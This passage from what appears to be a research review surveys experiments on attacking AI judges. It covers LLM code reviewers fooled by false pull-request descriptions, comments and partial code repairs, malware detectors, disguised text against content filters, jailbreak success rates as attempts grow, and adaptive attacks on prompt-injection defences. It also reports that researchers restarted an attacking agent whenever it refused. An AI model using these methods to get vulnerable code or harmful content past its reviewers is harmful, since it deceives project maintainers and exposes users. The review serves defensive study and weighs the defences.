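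Two control experiments separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra tries. In the first, Alexopoulos and colleagues resubmitted the rejected plain requests ten times each. Claude Code approved 7 of 160 and CodeRabbit 11 of 130, so repetition accounts for little of the attack's success. The second used the 17 cases in which revision had turned a rejection into an approval. For each case, the attacker wrote ten new descriptions without seeing any review. At least one was approved in only 7 cases.

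The second control also shows that some cases are harder than others, which makes repeated tries less effective in general. Claude Code approved 13 of 90 fresh descriptions, or 14%. If every description had the same 14% chance of approval, ten tries per case would have succeeded in about 79% of Claude Code's nine cases. They succeeded in four, or 44%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that feedback helped most with the changes that rarely get through on repeated tries without it.

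In practice, an attacker would test revisions on a private copy of the reviewer and send the real project only the final version. The project's operator would see none of the failed attempts, so stateful detection would have no history to examine. The real reviewer might still reject the request, though. When Alexopoulos and colleagues ran five more reviews of each successful request, Claude Code approved again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

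The experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. The researchers let Claude Code read files and search the web but not run the code, though running it might have exposed some of the false claims. The attacker also used the same model as the Claude Code reviewer. On the other hand, every vulnerability was already public, and the reviewers could search the project's history for the original fix.

In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) applied the same approach to code comments. A coding agent wrote 125 new C and C++ functions, each with a flaw that makes a program use an empty memory address and usually crash. Four research detectors judged the functions. OpenVul and VulnLLM-R are small models trained for this task. Vul-RAG, built on GPT-4o-mini, compares code with similar past vulnerabilities, and VulTrial has several copies of GPT-4o debate whether the code is safe.

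The attacker, another language model, ran the detectors locally with no rate limit and received an explanation with every verdict. It started from the detector's analysis of the bare function and wrote ten different comments in reply. If none worked, it revised them for up to five rounds, for a maximum of 60 comments per function. The attack changed the verdict to "benign" for 91.2% to 100% of the flaws that a detector had caught in the bare code. On 70 functions with a second kind of memory error, its success rate was 73.1% to 100%.

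As a control, Wu and Nita-Rotaru inserted one fixed sentence at the right spot, stating that the address was not empty. It worked on only 2.6% to 17.3% of the flaws. They credit tailoring for the higher success rate of their other comments, but they tried the fixed sentence only once and allowed up to 60 tries for the tailored comments. The detectors were also not fully consistent. VulTrial caught 105 of the bare functions in one run and 98 in another, so some of the 60 tries might have succeeded by luck. The experiment lacks a control with an equal number of tries, which Alexopoulos and colleagues included in theirs.

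All four detectors also use small or old models, so an attack success rate above 90% against them is a poor predictor of success against current reviewers. Gong and colleagues tested three text-only attacks, based on SEVRA-Bench, *When AI Agrees Too Much* and *ALIBI*, against reviewers built on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each attack succeeded on only 1.3% to 8.2% of vulnerabilities within five attempts.

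### Claims the judge cannot check

In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's experiment, the detectors had already found the flaw. The comments that changed their verdicts were usually claims that something outside the visible code made the flaw harmless, such as a guarantee from another part of the program or the result of an earlier analysis. The detectors could not confirm these claims, but they repeated them as fact and dropped their own correct findings. VulTrial's debate made the problem worse because, in some cases, the agent assigned to defend the code used the false comment as its defence and persuaded the agents that gave the verdict.

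SEVRA-Bench also shows this weakness. GPT-5.4-nano often rejected a request that claimed to include new tests, because it could see that the tests were missing. When the description of the same code instead cited an earlier approval that had never happened, the reviewer could not check the claim and often accepted it. Melo and colleagues found that, for most of the weaker reviewers, descriptions that relied on outside evidence worked best and those that the changed code contradicted worked worst.

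Honest developers constantly make such claims and are often right, so ignoring them all would be a bad rule. For example, a safety check may really be redundant if another function already performs it. Verifying that might require a judge to trace every path through a large program or repeat someone else's analysis, which takes far more work than an ordinary review. Judges therefore have to decide how much weight to give an unconfirmed claim, and the successful attacks exploit judges that let it outweigh evidence in the code.

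The kind of claim also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how models use evidence from other security tools, found that whether a model checks the evidence depends on whether that evidence indicates the code is safe or unsafe. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) found that models are better at spotting errors in written specifications than at spotting subtle errors in how code behaves. A false explanation is therefore hardest to catch when only a subtle detail of the code disproves it.

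Reassuring text appears to make judges more lenient without affecting how well they tell harmful code from harmless code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code with different information about the author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier scan. Detections and false alarms rose or fell together by nearly the same amount, so the added information moved the threshold (see the table in the first section) but did not improve the scores. Combining forged author details with a fake scan report hid up to 97% of the vulnerabilities that a model had previously detected.

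Alexopoulos and colleagues found an extreme case in a preliminary test on whole files. With neutral instructions, the older GPT-4o-mini flagged 97% of vulnerable files and 97% of files in which developers had fixed the vulnerability, so it was hardly distinguishing the two groups. When the instructions stated that the code had no such flaw, those rates fell to 4% and 2%. The newer Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell only from 96% to 89%.

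Alexopoulos and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with the real vulnerabilities and found that, under neutral instructions, between 46% and 71% of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts cited an unrelated problem. A reviewer that rejects harmful code for the wrong reason is easier to persuade, because the attacker can answer the stated objection truthfully without mentioning the real flaw.

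### Telling the judge to distrust text, or removing the text

The easiest defence to add is an instruction to treat comments as untrustworthy. It seemed to help in Thornton's experiment, where misleading comments caused 14 new misses under the standard instructions and 4 under sceptical ones. However, Thornton did not adapt the comments to the sceptical instructions. Wu and Nita-Rotaru let the attacker adapt to each defence, and the table gives the attacker's success rate after all the revisions.

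| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Same instruction, and judge the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
| Separate analysis of the code without comments | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

Only Vul-RAG benefited much from the instructions. The other detectors often described the comment as untrusted and then relied on it anyway. Early results also made the instruction to judge the code first look more effective than it was. Comments written before the defence existed fooled OpenVul on 51.3% of the flaws, but revising them brought that back up to 91.3%. Shahriar and colleagues likewise found that telling models to ignore the surrounding context did not stop their attack.

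In separate analysis, the detector first examines a copy of the code without comments, and a second run receives both that analysis and the full version. This stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R but few on VulTrial, because VulTrial's later agents could still use the comment to overturn the first analysis. Analyzing the code without comments therefore protects a judge only if later steps can't discard the findings.

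Wu and Nita-Rotaru's fourth defence used another language model to delete comments that it could not confirm from the visible code. Fewer than 3% of the attack comments got past this filter. That figure is not comparable with those in the table, because the attacker wrote the comments for undefended detectors and could not revise them against the filter. The filter is also an AI judge reading text that an attacker controls, so it could block fewer comments if the attacker tailored them to it.

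Hiding the description, commit message and code comments leaves an attacker no explanation to revise. In the experiment on Claude Code and CodeRabbit, hiding only the description restored the rejection in half of the 32 successful attacks. CodeRabbit still approved most of them, since the commit message or comments could contain the same argument. With all three hidden, the only changes still approved were the four that had passed with a plain description. Cloudflare also recommends removing comments before a model examines a script.

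Hiding explanations from the reviewer removes true ones along with false ones. A description tells the reviewer what a change is for, and without it the deliberate removal of an outdated check can look like a mistake. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested hiding text only on vulnerable changes, so their results don't show how many honest requests it would block. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected removing all comments as a defence because earlier research had found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities.

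Thornton reports a loss of this kind for DeepSeek Chat, one of the weaker commercial models, which found 93% of the vulnerabilities with misleading comments present and 89% with all comments removed. This is weak evidence that removing comments does harm, because the model had also found 89% in the original bare code, and Thornton had already judged that four-point difference too small to be significant. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 found slightly more vulnerabilities after the comments were removed.

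A judge can also review the code twice, once with the comments and once without, and keep every problem that either review finds. A false comment can't remove anything found in the review without comments, and the judge can still use true comments in the other. In Thornton's test this found 96.1% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 93.2% when the models saw only the code without comments, at twice the cost. Giving the models warnings from conventional security scanners did slightly better, at 96.9%, and needed only one review. But Thornton had checked beforehand that such scanners could detect every vulnerability in the sample, and real attackers would try to use vulnerabilities that scanners miss. Thornton did not measure false alarms for either method, and keeping every finding from two reviews can only add to them.

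## Experiments that revise the code after each review

An attacker who can change only the text around a harmful change has to persuade the reviewer that the flaw it found is harmless, but one who can also change the code can fix that flaw and still leave the program open to attack. Gong and colleagues built the Adaptive Feedback-guided Code Revision Attack (AFCRA) to measure how often this works. Their study, published in October 2026, is the main evidence on the question.

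The AFCRA-Bench benchmark contains 159 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 132 software projects, covering 84 types of weakness. Each comes with a working *exploit*, an input or small program that triggers the vulnerability, and an environment in which to run it. The attacker was a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. It submitted vulnerable code as a pull request on GitHub, and a second agent reviewed the request from a separate account. After a rejection, the attacker read the review, revised the code and submitted it again, for at most five reviews per vulnerability. In the main experiment, it could not reply to the reviewer or change the request's title or description.

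Gong and colleagues ran the attack against two reviewers, Claude Code running Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5.

### Counting only approvals of exploitable code

When researchers vary only the text, the code stays vulnerable and every approval is a mistake. Once the attacker can change the code, some approvals will be correct, because the simplest way to satisfy a reviewer is to remove the vulnerability. If a study counted every approval as a successful attack, an attacker who accidentally fixed every vulnerability would get a perfect score. Gong and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the reviewer approved the code and an exploit still worked on it.

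A revision can also break the original exploit without removing the vulnerability, so another agent inspected the revised code, adapted the exploit if necessary and ran it. As a further check, a researcher judged 66 pieces of code without knowing their origin. Half were the approved attacks on the Sonnet 5 reviewer, and half were the developers' real fixes for the same vulnerabilities. The researcher was unsure about two and agreed with the exploit tests on 61 of the other 64.

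A patch that blocks one exploit may leave others working, even when its author is honest. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent repair 101 known vulnerabilities while another attacked each repaired program. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different exploit for the same vulnerability after the patch had blocked the first.

Human developers also make incomplete repairs. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a library used by the Java build tool Maven, fixed a flaw that let an archive write files outside the folder chosen for it. The fix still let archives write into some neighbouring folders, and the developers closed that gap more than nine years later. An incomplete repair is therefore poor evidence that its author is an attacker.

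### How harm survives a repair

A reviewer usually objects to particular lines of code, but a vulnerability is a behaviour of the whole program. After the attacker changes those lines, other lines may still produce the same behaviour, or the replacement may reintroduce it. In one AFCRA case, the reviewer objected to a text-matching pattern that certain inputs could make extremely slow. The attacker replaced it with ordinary code that was also extremely slow on such inputs. The reviewer confirmed that the pattern was gone and approved the change without measuring how long the new code took.

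Sometimes the reviewer objects to the wrong problem. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), CodeRabbit examined 12 pull requests containing previously undisclosed vulnerabilities from widely used projects. It blocked ten of them, but only four of its reviews identified the real vulnerability and supported the finding with evidence from the code. In the other six, CodeRabbit named a different problem or did not establish the right one. An honest author could fix everything in such a review and resubmit code that was just as dangerous.

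Twelve cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate. Chen and colleagues also used their own reviewer, PRGuard, to find these vulnerabilities, so its better score of 10 out of 12 on the same cases is not a fair comparison.

Partly repaired code may also be harder to judge. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) tested specialised vulnerability-detection models on code that developers had fixed incompletely. The share of vulnerabilities the models caught was 7% to 28% lower than for those fixed with a single patch. AFCRA deliberately produces the same kind of code, though the size of the drop may not apply to a general coding agent.

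### Results over five reviews

The table compares AFCRA with three text-only attacks, each limited to five attempts on the same 159 vulnerabilities. The text-only attacks are adapted from those in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, SEVRA-Bench and ALIBI.

| Attack | What the attacker could change | Successes against Sonnet 5 | Successes against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFCRA | Code | 33 (20.8%) | 25 (15.7%) |
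| *When AI Agrees Too Much* | Title and description, after each review | 13 (8.2%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| SEVRA-Bench | Description, without feedback | 7 (4.4%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| ALIBI | One code comment, after each review | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (1.3%) |

The 95% confidence intervals for AFCRA are 15.2% to 27.7% against Sonnet 5 and 10.9% to 22.2% against GPT-5.5. They overlap too much to establish which reviewer is harder to fool. AFCRA's lead over each text-only attack is statistically significant for both reviewers.

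AFCRA, which changes the code, succeeded on 33 vulnerabilities against Sonnet 5, including 27 that no text-only attack got approved. The text-only attacks succeeded on 12 that AFCRA did not. An attacker who tried all four methods would therefore have succeeded on 45 of the 159 vulnerabilities, or 28.3%, but would have had up to 20 attempts at each instead of five.

Against Sonnet 5, AFCRA succeeded 10 times in the first round, a 6.3% success rate, before the attacker had seen any feedback. The next four rounds added 12, 4, 4 and 3 successes. Feedback can therefore have contributed to at most 23 of the 33 successes.

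By the repeated-tries formula, five independent tries at the first-round rate would succeed on about 28% of the vulnerabilities, or 44. AFCRA succeeded on 11 fewer even with feedback, most likely because the cases differ in difficulty and the attacker spent the later rounds on vulnerabilities that this reviewer rarely or never approves.

The comparison with 28% is weak evidence because the first-round rate rests on only ten approvals. A plausible range for that rate is 3.5% to 11.2%, which would put the five-try figure between 16% and 45%. The decline across rounds is more convincing. If every rejected attack continued, about 7% of submissions in the first two rounds succeeded, compared with under 3% in the last three. The attacker may also have run out of ideas, or the reviewer may have grown stricter over the discussion. Whatever the cause, extending the attack to 50 rounds would probably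 add far fewer successes than the formula predicts.

AFCRA assumes an attacker who already has a working exploit and can run it on each revision before submitting. A revision that accidentally removed the vulnerability did not count as one of the five rounds. An attacker who only suspected a vulnerability, or could not test for it, would waste some attempts on code that was no longer harmful.

The models' safeguards also interfered with the experiment. GPT-5.5 usually refused to play the attacker, which is one reason Gong and colleagues used Sonnet 5. They had applied to Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes for security researchers. When the attacking agent refused, they started a new one with the same instructions and did not count the refusal as a round. An attacker without such access might face more refusals, although one using a model with few safeguards might face none. The run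 against Sonnet 5 cost $421 in model usage, or about $13 per success.

### What the reviewer's explanation adds

To measure how much feedback helps the attacker, Gong and colleagues repeated the attack on the Sonnet 5 reviewer with parts of each review hidden. When the attacker saw only the verdict, the attack succeeded on 19 of the 159 vulnerabilities (11.9%). When the attacker also saw the location of the problem, it succeeded on 25 (15.7%). In the main experiment, where the attacker saw the full review, including the explanation, it succeeded on 33 (20.8%).

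Compared with the verdict alone, the full review gained 14 successes and lost none, which is the only statistically significant difference. Adding just the location to the verdict gained eight and lost two, and then adding the explanation gained ten and lost two, but neither step is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that location and explanation together help the attacker, but not how much each contributes.

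The effect looks larger without the first round, when no attacker has feedback yet. If all three versions began with about ten successes, later rounds added about nine when the attacker received only the verdict and 23 when it received the full review.

The two runs with reduced feedback also each used roughly an eighth as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the run with full reviews, and Gong and colleagues don't explain why. The explanations in the full reviews may have given the attacker more to use, but some of the gain could come from the agents doing more work.

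It is also odd that all 19 attacks that succeeded with verdict-only feedback succeeded with the full review too. Separate runs of these agents usually differ much more, as the tests of other attack variants below show. The reduced-feedback runs may have reused the first-round submissions from the main experiment. That would also explain part of the difference in token use and make the comparison of feedback fairer.

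Gong and colleagues recommend full explanations for ordinary problems but suggest withholding the location and explanation once a security-sensitive issue appears. By their figures, this would cut successful attacks by about two-fifths, but it would also withhold details that honest contributors need to fix their code. It would be less effective against an attacker who can run the same reviewer privately, as in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, and read the full explanation.

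### Changing code and text together

AFCRA's success rate more than doubled when the attacker could also edit the pull request's title and description and reply to the reviewer. The Sonnet 5 reviewer then approved exploitable code for 70 of the 159 vulnerabilities (44.0%, confidence interval 36.5% to 51.8%). This attack had 47 successes after two reviews, more than the code-only version had after five.

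Neither kind of text added much on its own. Code changes alone succeeded on 33 vulnerabilities, compared with 41 when combined with edits to the title and description and 36 when combined with replies. Neither increase is statistically significant. If the two effects had added up, the attacker with full freedom would have succeeded on about 44.

In the successful cases that Gong and colleagues describe, the attacker made a real but partial repair to the code and claimed in the text that it also covered the remaining danger. The reviewer could confirm that the repair existed and then accepted the broader claim without tracing it through the program. A partial repair makes such a claim more believable because the reviewer finds that some of what the attacker wrote is true.

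The study did not test an attacker who could reply to the reviewer and revise the title and description but not the code, so it can't show how much of the 44.0% depends on changing the code. The attack that revised only the title and description reached 8.2%, but it did not allow replies. Replies may be particularly useful when the attacker can also revise the description to match them, whether or not the code changes.

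### Why earlier studies report higher success rates

All three text-only attacks did much worse here than in the studies that introduced them. ALIBI dropped the most, from 91.2–100% on its four original detectors to 1.3% on both of Gong and colleagues' reviewers.

The number of attempts explains little of the difference. Wu and Nita-Rotaru allowed up to 60 comments per flaw, in ten styles, while Gong and colleagues allowed five attempts in one style. But Gong and colleagues appear to have used the most effective style from the original study, where its first comment changed 36.9% of the verdicts. Five attempts should have been plenty if their reviewers had been as easy to persuade.

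ALIBI used small or older detectors, mostly on single functions, while Gong and colleagues used newer models running as coding agents on a pull request. An agent that can search a project may be able to check a claim about code elsewhere in it.

The vulnerabilities differed too. ALIBI's main test used one kind of flaw, a missing check for an empty memory address. Another part of the program can make that check unnecessary, so a comment falsely claiming that it does is plausible. AFCRA-Bench covers 84 kinds of weakness, and for some of them a similar claim is unlikely to be convincing.

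ALIBI's original attacker also had better access, since it often saw a detector's full reasoning, while Gong and colleagues' attacker saw only the written review.

The studies also count successes differently, which makes the contrast sharper. Wu and Nita-Rotaru included only flaws that a detector had caught before they added any comment. Gong and colleagues included all 159 vulnerabilities, so their successes could include code that the reviewer would have approved even without an added comment. No experiment has changed the judges, vulnerabilities and access one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the drop.

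Alexopoulos and colleagues got 32 of 33 vulnerable changes approved, compared with 8.2% and 1.3% for the version Gong and colleagues tested. The limit of five reviews can't explain the difference for Claude Code, which had approved all 17 changes it reviewed by the fifth review in the original study. Claude Code was running older models in that study, from the Claude 4.5 generation. The original attacker could also rewrite commit messages and code comments, while Gong and colleagues' version could change only the title and description.

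SEVRA-Bench offers a closer comparison because GPT-5.5 was a reviewer in both studies. It was already one of the most robust reviewers in SEVRA-Bench, although a coherent explanation could still lead it to approve a request. In Gong and colleagues' test, it approved only two of 159 requests after seeing five descriptions of each. Any difference between the two results can't be due to a newer model, but it may be due to the test conditions. Melo and colleagues filtered their requests for difficulty and did not mention security in their instructions, whereas Gong and colleagues' default instructions told the reviewer to check security along with correctness, quality and performance.

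AFCRA's figures may not hold in other studies either. Each of the older attacks did best in the study that introduced it, and only AFCRA's creators have tested AFCRA. They ran each version once, on vulnerabilities that were already public, so the reviewers may have learned about some of them or their fixes during training and done better than they would on an unknown flaw. The comparison between attacks is more reliable than the percentages, because the study tested all four against the same reviewers and vulnerabilities, with the same number of attempts.

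### Defences tested on the successful attacks

Gong and colleagues took the 33 vulnerabilities on which AFCRA had beaten the Sonnet 5 reviewer and repeated the attacks against five stronger reviewers, with full feedback and five new rounds. They counted an attack as caught if the reviewer never approved exploitable code. All the reviewers ran on Sonnet 5 except the one in the second row, which used the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1.

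| Reviewer | Attacks caught, of 33 | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Default (original run) | 0 | $12 |
| Fable 5.1 with the default instructions | 18 | $96 |
| Must run conventional code-scanning tools | 20 | $50 |
| Must reread the whole change in every round | 22 | $53 |
| Must check that the revision removes the root cause | 23 | $52 |
| Receives the exploit and must run it | 29 | $73 |

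Gong and colleagues selected these 33 cases because the default reviewer had approved them. The first row reuses that original run, so the default reviewer's zero is not the result of a control experiment. Because the attacker and the reviewer both behave somewhat randomly, a second run with the default reviewer would almost certainly have stopped some of the attacks too.

The experiments with text and replies give a rough idea of how many attacks would fail on a plain rerun. Those attacks faced the same default reviewer and failed on 9, 16 and 13 of the same 33 vulnerabilities, even though the attacker could change more than before. If a plain rerun did about as badly, between a quarter and a half of the attacks would count as caught with no defence. Fable 5.1 caught 18, barely above that range. Checking the root cause caught 23, which probably includes a real improvement, but a much smaller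 one than a comparison with zero implies. Only the reviewer that ran the supplied exploit caught far more than chance is likely to produce.

For the same reason, it means little that every attack was caught by at least one of the five defences. If each defence caught 40% of the attacks by chance, five independent defences would together catch about 92%.

The extra cost is easier to establish, although the totals exaggerate it. In total, the defended reviews cost four to eight times as much as the default ones, partly because a caught attack goes through more rounds than one that succeeds early. Assuming every caught attack used all five rounds, checking the root cause cost about 2.6 times as much per review as the default, and running the exploit cost about three times as much.

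None of the defences rejected a genuine fix. Gong and colleagues gave all six reviewers the developers' real repairs for the 33 vulnerabilities, and the reviewers approved them in all 198 reviews. But each reviewer saw only 33 fixes, so the result is consistent with a false-rejection rate of up to about 9%. These were also finished repairs for known vulnerabilities, and the models may have seen them in training. A stricter reviewer might raise more false alarms on ordinary pull requests, which include unfinished and unusual work.

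A stricter reviewer can still check for the wrong problem. In one case, the reviewer that was told to look for the root cause tested whether an attacker could tamper with the program's shared objects. The real vulnerability was a way to crash the program, and the reviewer approved code that still crashed.

Running a supplied exploit avoids most of this guesswork, but the project must have the exploit. A project can keep one for each vulnerability it has already fixed and run them all on every new change, which would guard against somebody reintroducing an old flaw. It will not have one for a new flaw that an attacker has found or created. Even when it had the exploit, the reviewer approved four of the 33 attacks. The reasons included a test that missed one way to trigger the harm, a substitute test that checked for a different flaw, and software missing from the test environment.

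Iranmanesh and colleagues address uncovered routes by attacking every new version of the code. Their system starts from a vulnerability report and builds its own exploit. After each patch, an agent looks for another exploit that still works, and the final patch has to block every one found. They then tested the final patches against separate exploits that the developers' official fixes are known to stop. The patches blocked 84.7% of these, compared with 78.1% for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass. About 15% still worked, even though the agent writing the patches was trying to stop them all.

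## Experiments on malware detectors, content filters and AI graders

In the AFCRA experiments, a program could check whether an attack had worked by running the exploit on the approved code. Malware can be checked in a similar way, by running a suspect file in isolation and watching what it does. No program can confirm that a post is still hateful after its author has disguised it, and reviewers of a scientific paper often disagree about what score it deserves. Attackers face different obstacles with these judges than with code reviewers, and their success rates measure different things.

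### Malware detectors before and after the attacker adapts

In the npm study by Wyss and colleagues, the detector caught all 209 malicious samples with as few as 8 false alarms in 2,000, which is about the best result a detector can get when nobody is adapting to it. But only 46 of the samples were real malicious updates. The other 163 were copies of well-known packages with malware added, apparently all from one campaign, so the set is less varied than 209 unrelated samples would be. The researchers had also used the models' answers about all 46 real updates to train the classifier that turns an answer into a verdict. Only 109 of the malicious samples, all of them copies, were new to that classifier.

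Half of the real updates contained *obfuscated* code, which is deliberately made hard to read. The study compared the language models with RogueOne, a conventional program-analysis tool, which caught 39 of the 44 real updates it managed to analyse and did worst on complicated obfuscation. The language models caught every one. They understood little of what the hidden code did but often cited the obfuscation itself as a reason for suspicion, which an attacker who knows this can remove by leaving the code unobfuscated.

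Wyss and colleagues then rewrote two kinds of historical attack by hand to try to evade the models. The models flagged heavily disguised code and every attempt to give them instructions. Milder changes that kept the code looking ordinary got past GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o detected attacks that used one of these changes at a time, but not attacks that combined them.

All three detectors could therefore be beaten, though the models tested are now old. The researchers don't report a success rate or how many versions they tried, so the result can't show how many queries an attacker would need. They also don't describe running the rewritten updates to confirm that the malware still worked.

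The researchers also found it easy to write harmless updates that all three models flagged. An attacker could use these to overwhelm the people who check alerts. If the operator responded by raising the threshold, more real malware would get through.

In a live trial of almost three months, GPT-4o read 7,661 updates to popular npm packages and flagged seven, none of them clearly malicious. This is good evidence that false alarms are manageable, but the trial did not measure missed malware, because the researchers examined only the seven flagged updates.

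### Text filters after one attempt and after three

Unlike malware, which has to run on a computer, a post only has to reach its readers. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* by placing short harmful phrases inside harmless text and changing how the phrases looked on the page. People notice layout and emphasis, while most filters process only the sequence of characters. In a survey, 92% of participants recognised the harmful content in the layout the attacker tried first.

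The attack targeted 13 filters and received only a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict from each. For six of the filters, the table shows the share of harmful texts caught, as a range across five categories such as hate and self-harm.

| Filter | Original phrase | After one disguised attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 78–97% | 0–3% |
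| Google's Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |

After three attempts, detection fell below 1% on every filter, and over 86% of readers could still recognise the content. The repeated-tries formula gives a similar result, predicting less than 0.5% detection after three independent attempts at Azure's first-attempt detection rates. Few of the hard cases that slow repeated attacks elsewhere appear here.

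The attacker worked down a list of layouts that the researchers had ranked beforehand by how well people could read them, and used each filter's verdict only to decide whether to stop. The attack is therefore non-adaptive in the sense explained in the section on theory, and withholding scores and explanations would not hinder it.

Some of the drop in detection comes from the added harmless text rather than the visual disguise. The original phrases stood alone, and putting them inside harmless text was enough by itself to get about 70% past Perspective. Survey participants probably read more carefully than people scrolling through posts, so fewer real readers might notice the message.

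Older attacks, which alter characters or swap words, got between 5% and 63% of the same material past the filters. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) examined such attacks more closely by repeating the experiments in HateBench, a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues that tested hate-speech filters on text written by language models. These filters return a score, which an attacker can use to choose the next change to the text.

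On the original 120 texts, most success rates were within a percentage point of the published ones, but OpenAI's older filter already passed six of those texts unaltered. On a fresh random sample, success rates were about six points lower on average. OpenAI's newer filter was slightly harder to evade than the older one.

Becker and colleagues also read some of the altered texts. Of ten paraphrases aimed at Perspective, five no longer attacked the same group and four were no longer hateful. The sample is tiny, but a researcher who checked only the filter's verdict would have counted such texts as successful attacks.

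Attackers can try repeatedly to get past these filters at very little cost. OpenAI and Google let people query their filters for free, and Becker and colleagues sent Perspective up to 60 requests a minute.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Three attempts reveal little about the shape of the curve. The best-known data come from *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A refusal is much like a judge's rejection, except that the model is judging its own answer. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent random variations of 159 harmful requests to several models until each model complied or the attempts ran out. They switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, so these are not tests of content filters.

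Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, 41% within 100 varied attempts, and 78% within 10,000. If every request had been equally hard, compliance would have risen from 41% after 100 attempts to 99.5% after 1,000. It rose much more slowly because some requests are much harder than others, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' data.

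Hughes and colleagues described the curve with a power law. If *S* is the share of requests that have succeeded after *N* attempts, then

−log *S* = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. A curve through the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has *b* of about 0.28 and would reach 88% at 100,000 attempts. For text requests, fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates.

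*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers an explanation for errors in that direction. In its model, each request has a barrier *E*, a single attempt succeeds with probability e^(−*E*), and the barriers roughly follow a bell curve across requests. The share of requests for which all *N* attempts fail is then approximately the average of exp(−*N*e^(−*E*)).

After many attempts, only requests with unusually high barriers still fail. A bell curve has so few of these that the share still failing eventually falls faster than any fixed power law. With the values Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, doubling the number of attempts removes about 30% of the remaining failures at around 100 attempts and about 65% at around 10,000. An operator who extended a power law from a test of 100 attempts would underestimate a persistent attacker.

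Biroli tested five small open models. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of a request, which an outsider can't do to a hosted model. A check with altered characters gave the same general structure. These results are decent evidence against assuming a fixed power law, but the percentages won't carry over to a commercial judge.

With 500 attempts on text, varying the request produced between 3.5 and 22 times as many successes as resending it unchanged. At temperature zero, resending barely helped. When Hughes and colleagues resent a variation that had succeeded, it worked only about 20% of the time, whereas in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Claude Code approved the successful requests again 76% of the time. An explanation written to answer a reviewer's objections apparently changes the reviewer's judgement more reliably than random variation does.

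A defence's average success against single attempts does not reliably predict its success against repeated ones. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences for the same model on 100 harmful requests, with 100 attempts at each request. The first defence stopped 99.8% of attempts but failed on 12 requests, while the second stopped 95.6% and failed on 10.

If each defence's mistakes had been spread evenly across the requests, the first would have failed on about 18 and the second on about 99. The second defence, a separate classifier, must therefore have made nearly all its mistakes on a few requests that it let through repeatedly. The first defence asked the model under attack to judge the request as part of writing its answer, so each new attempt also gave the attacker another random verdict. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate,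 deterministic step, though they did not measure what that would cost or how many honest requests it would block.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence let through 2% of a fixed set of injections and 96% of the adapted ones.

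Four of the 12 defenses were stand-alone filters, which operators place in front of a model. The attacker saw the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. An attack counted as a success only if it passed the filter and also made the model behind it carry out the injected task. The attacker's success rate exceeded 90% against three of the filters, including Google's commercial Model Armor, and reached 71% against the fourth, PIGuard.

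Many of the successful inputs looked like routine business messages. A filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

People did even better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues organised an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of test cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every case. Pooling the contestants' efforts favours the humans in this comparison, but real attackers can pool their efforts too.

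The jump from near zero to over 90% overstates what adaptation alone contributes. The new attacks were also better designed and used far more computing power, which Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit because they wanted to know whether each defence could hold at all. Unlike Alexopoulos and colleagues, they ran no control experiments that gave the old attacks an equal number of attempts. Their results show that a low attack success rate on a fixed test is weak evidence of security, but they don't show how quickly an ordinary attacker would break through.

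### Graders that approve wrong answers

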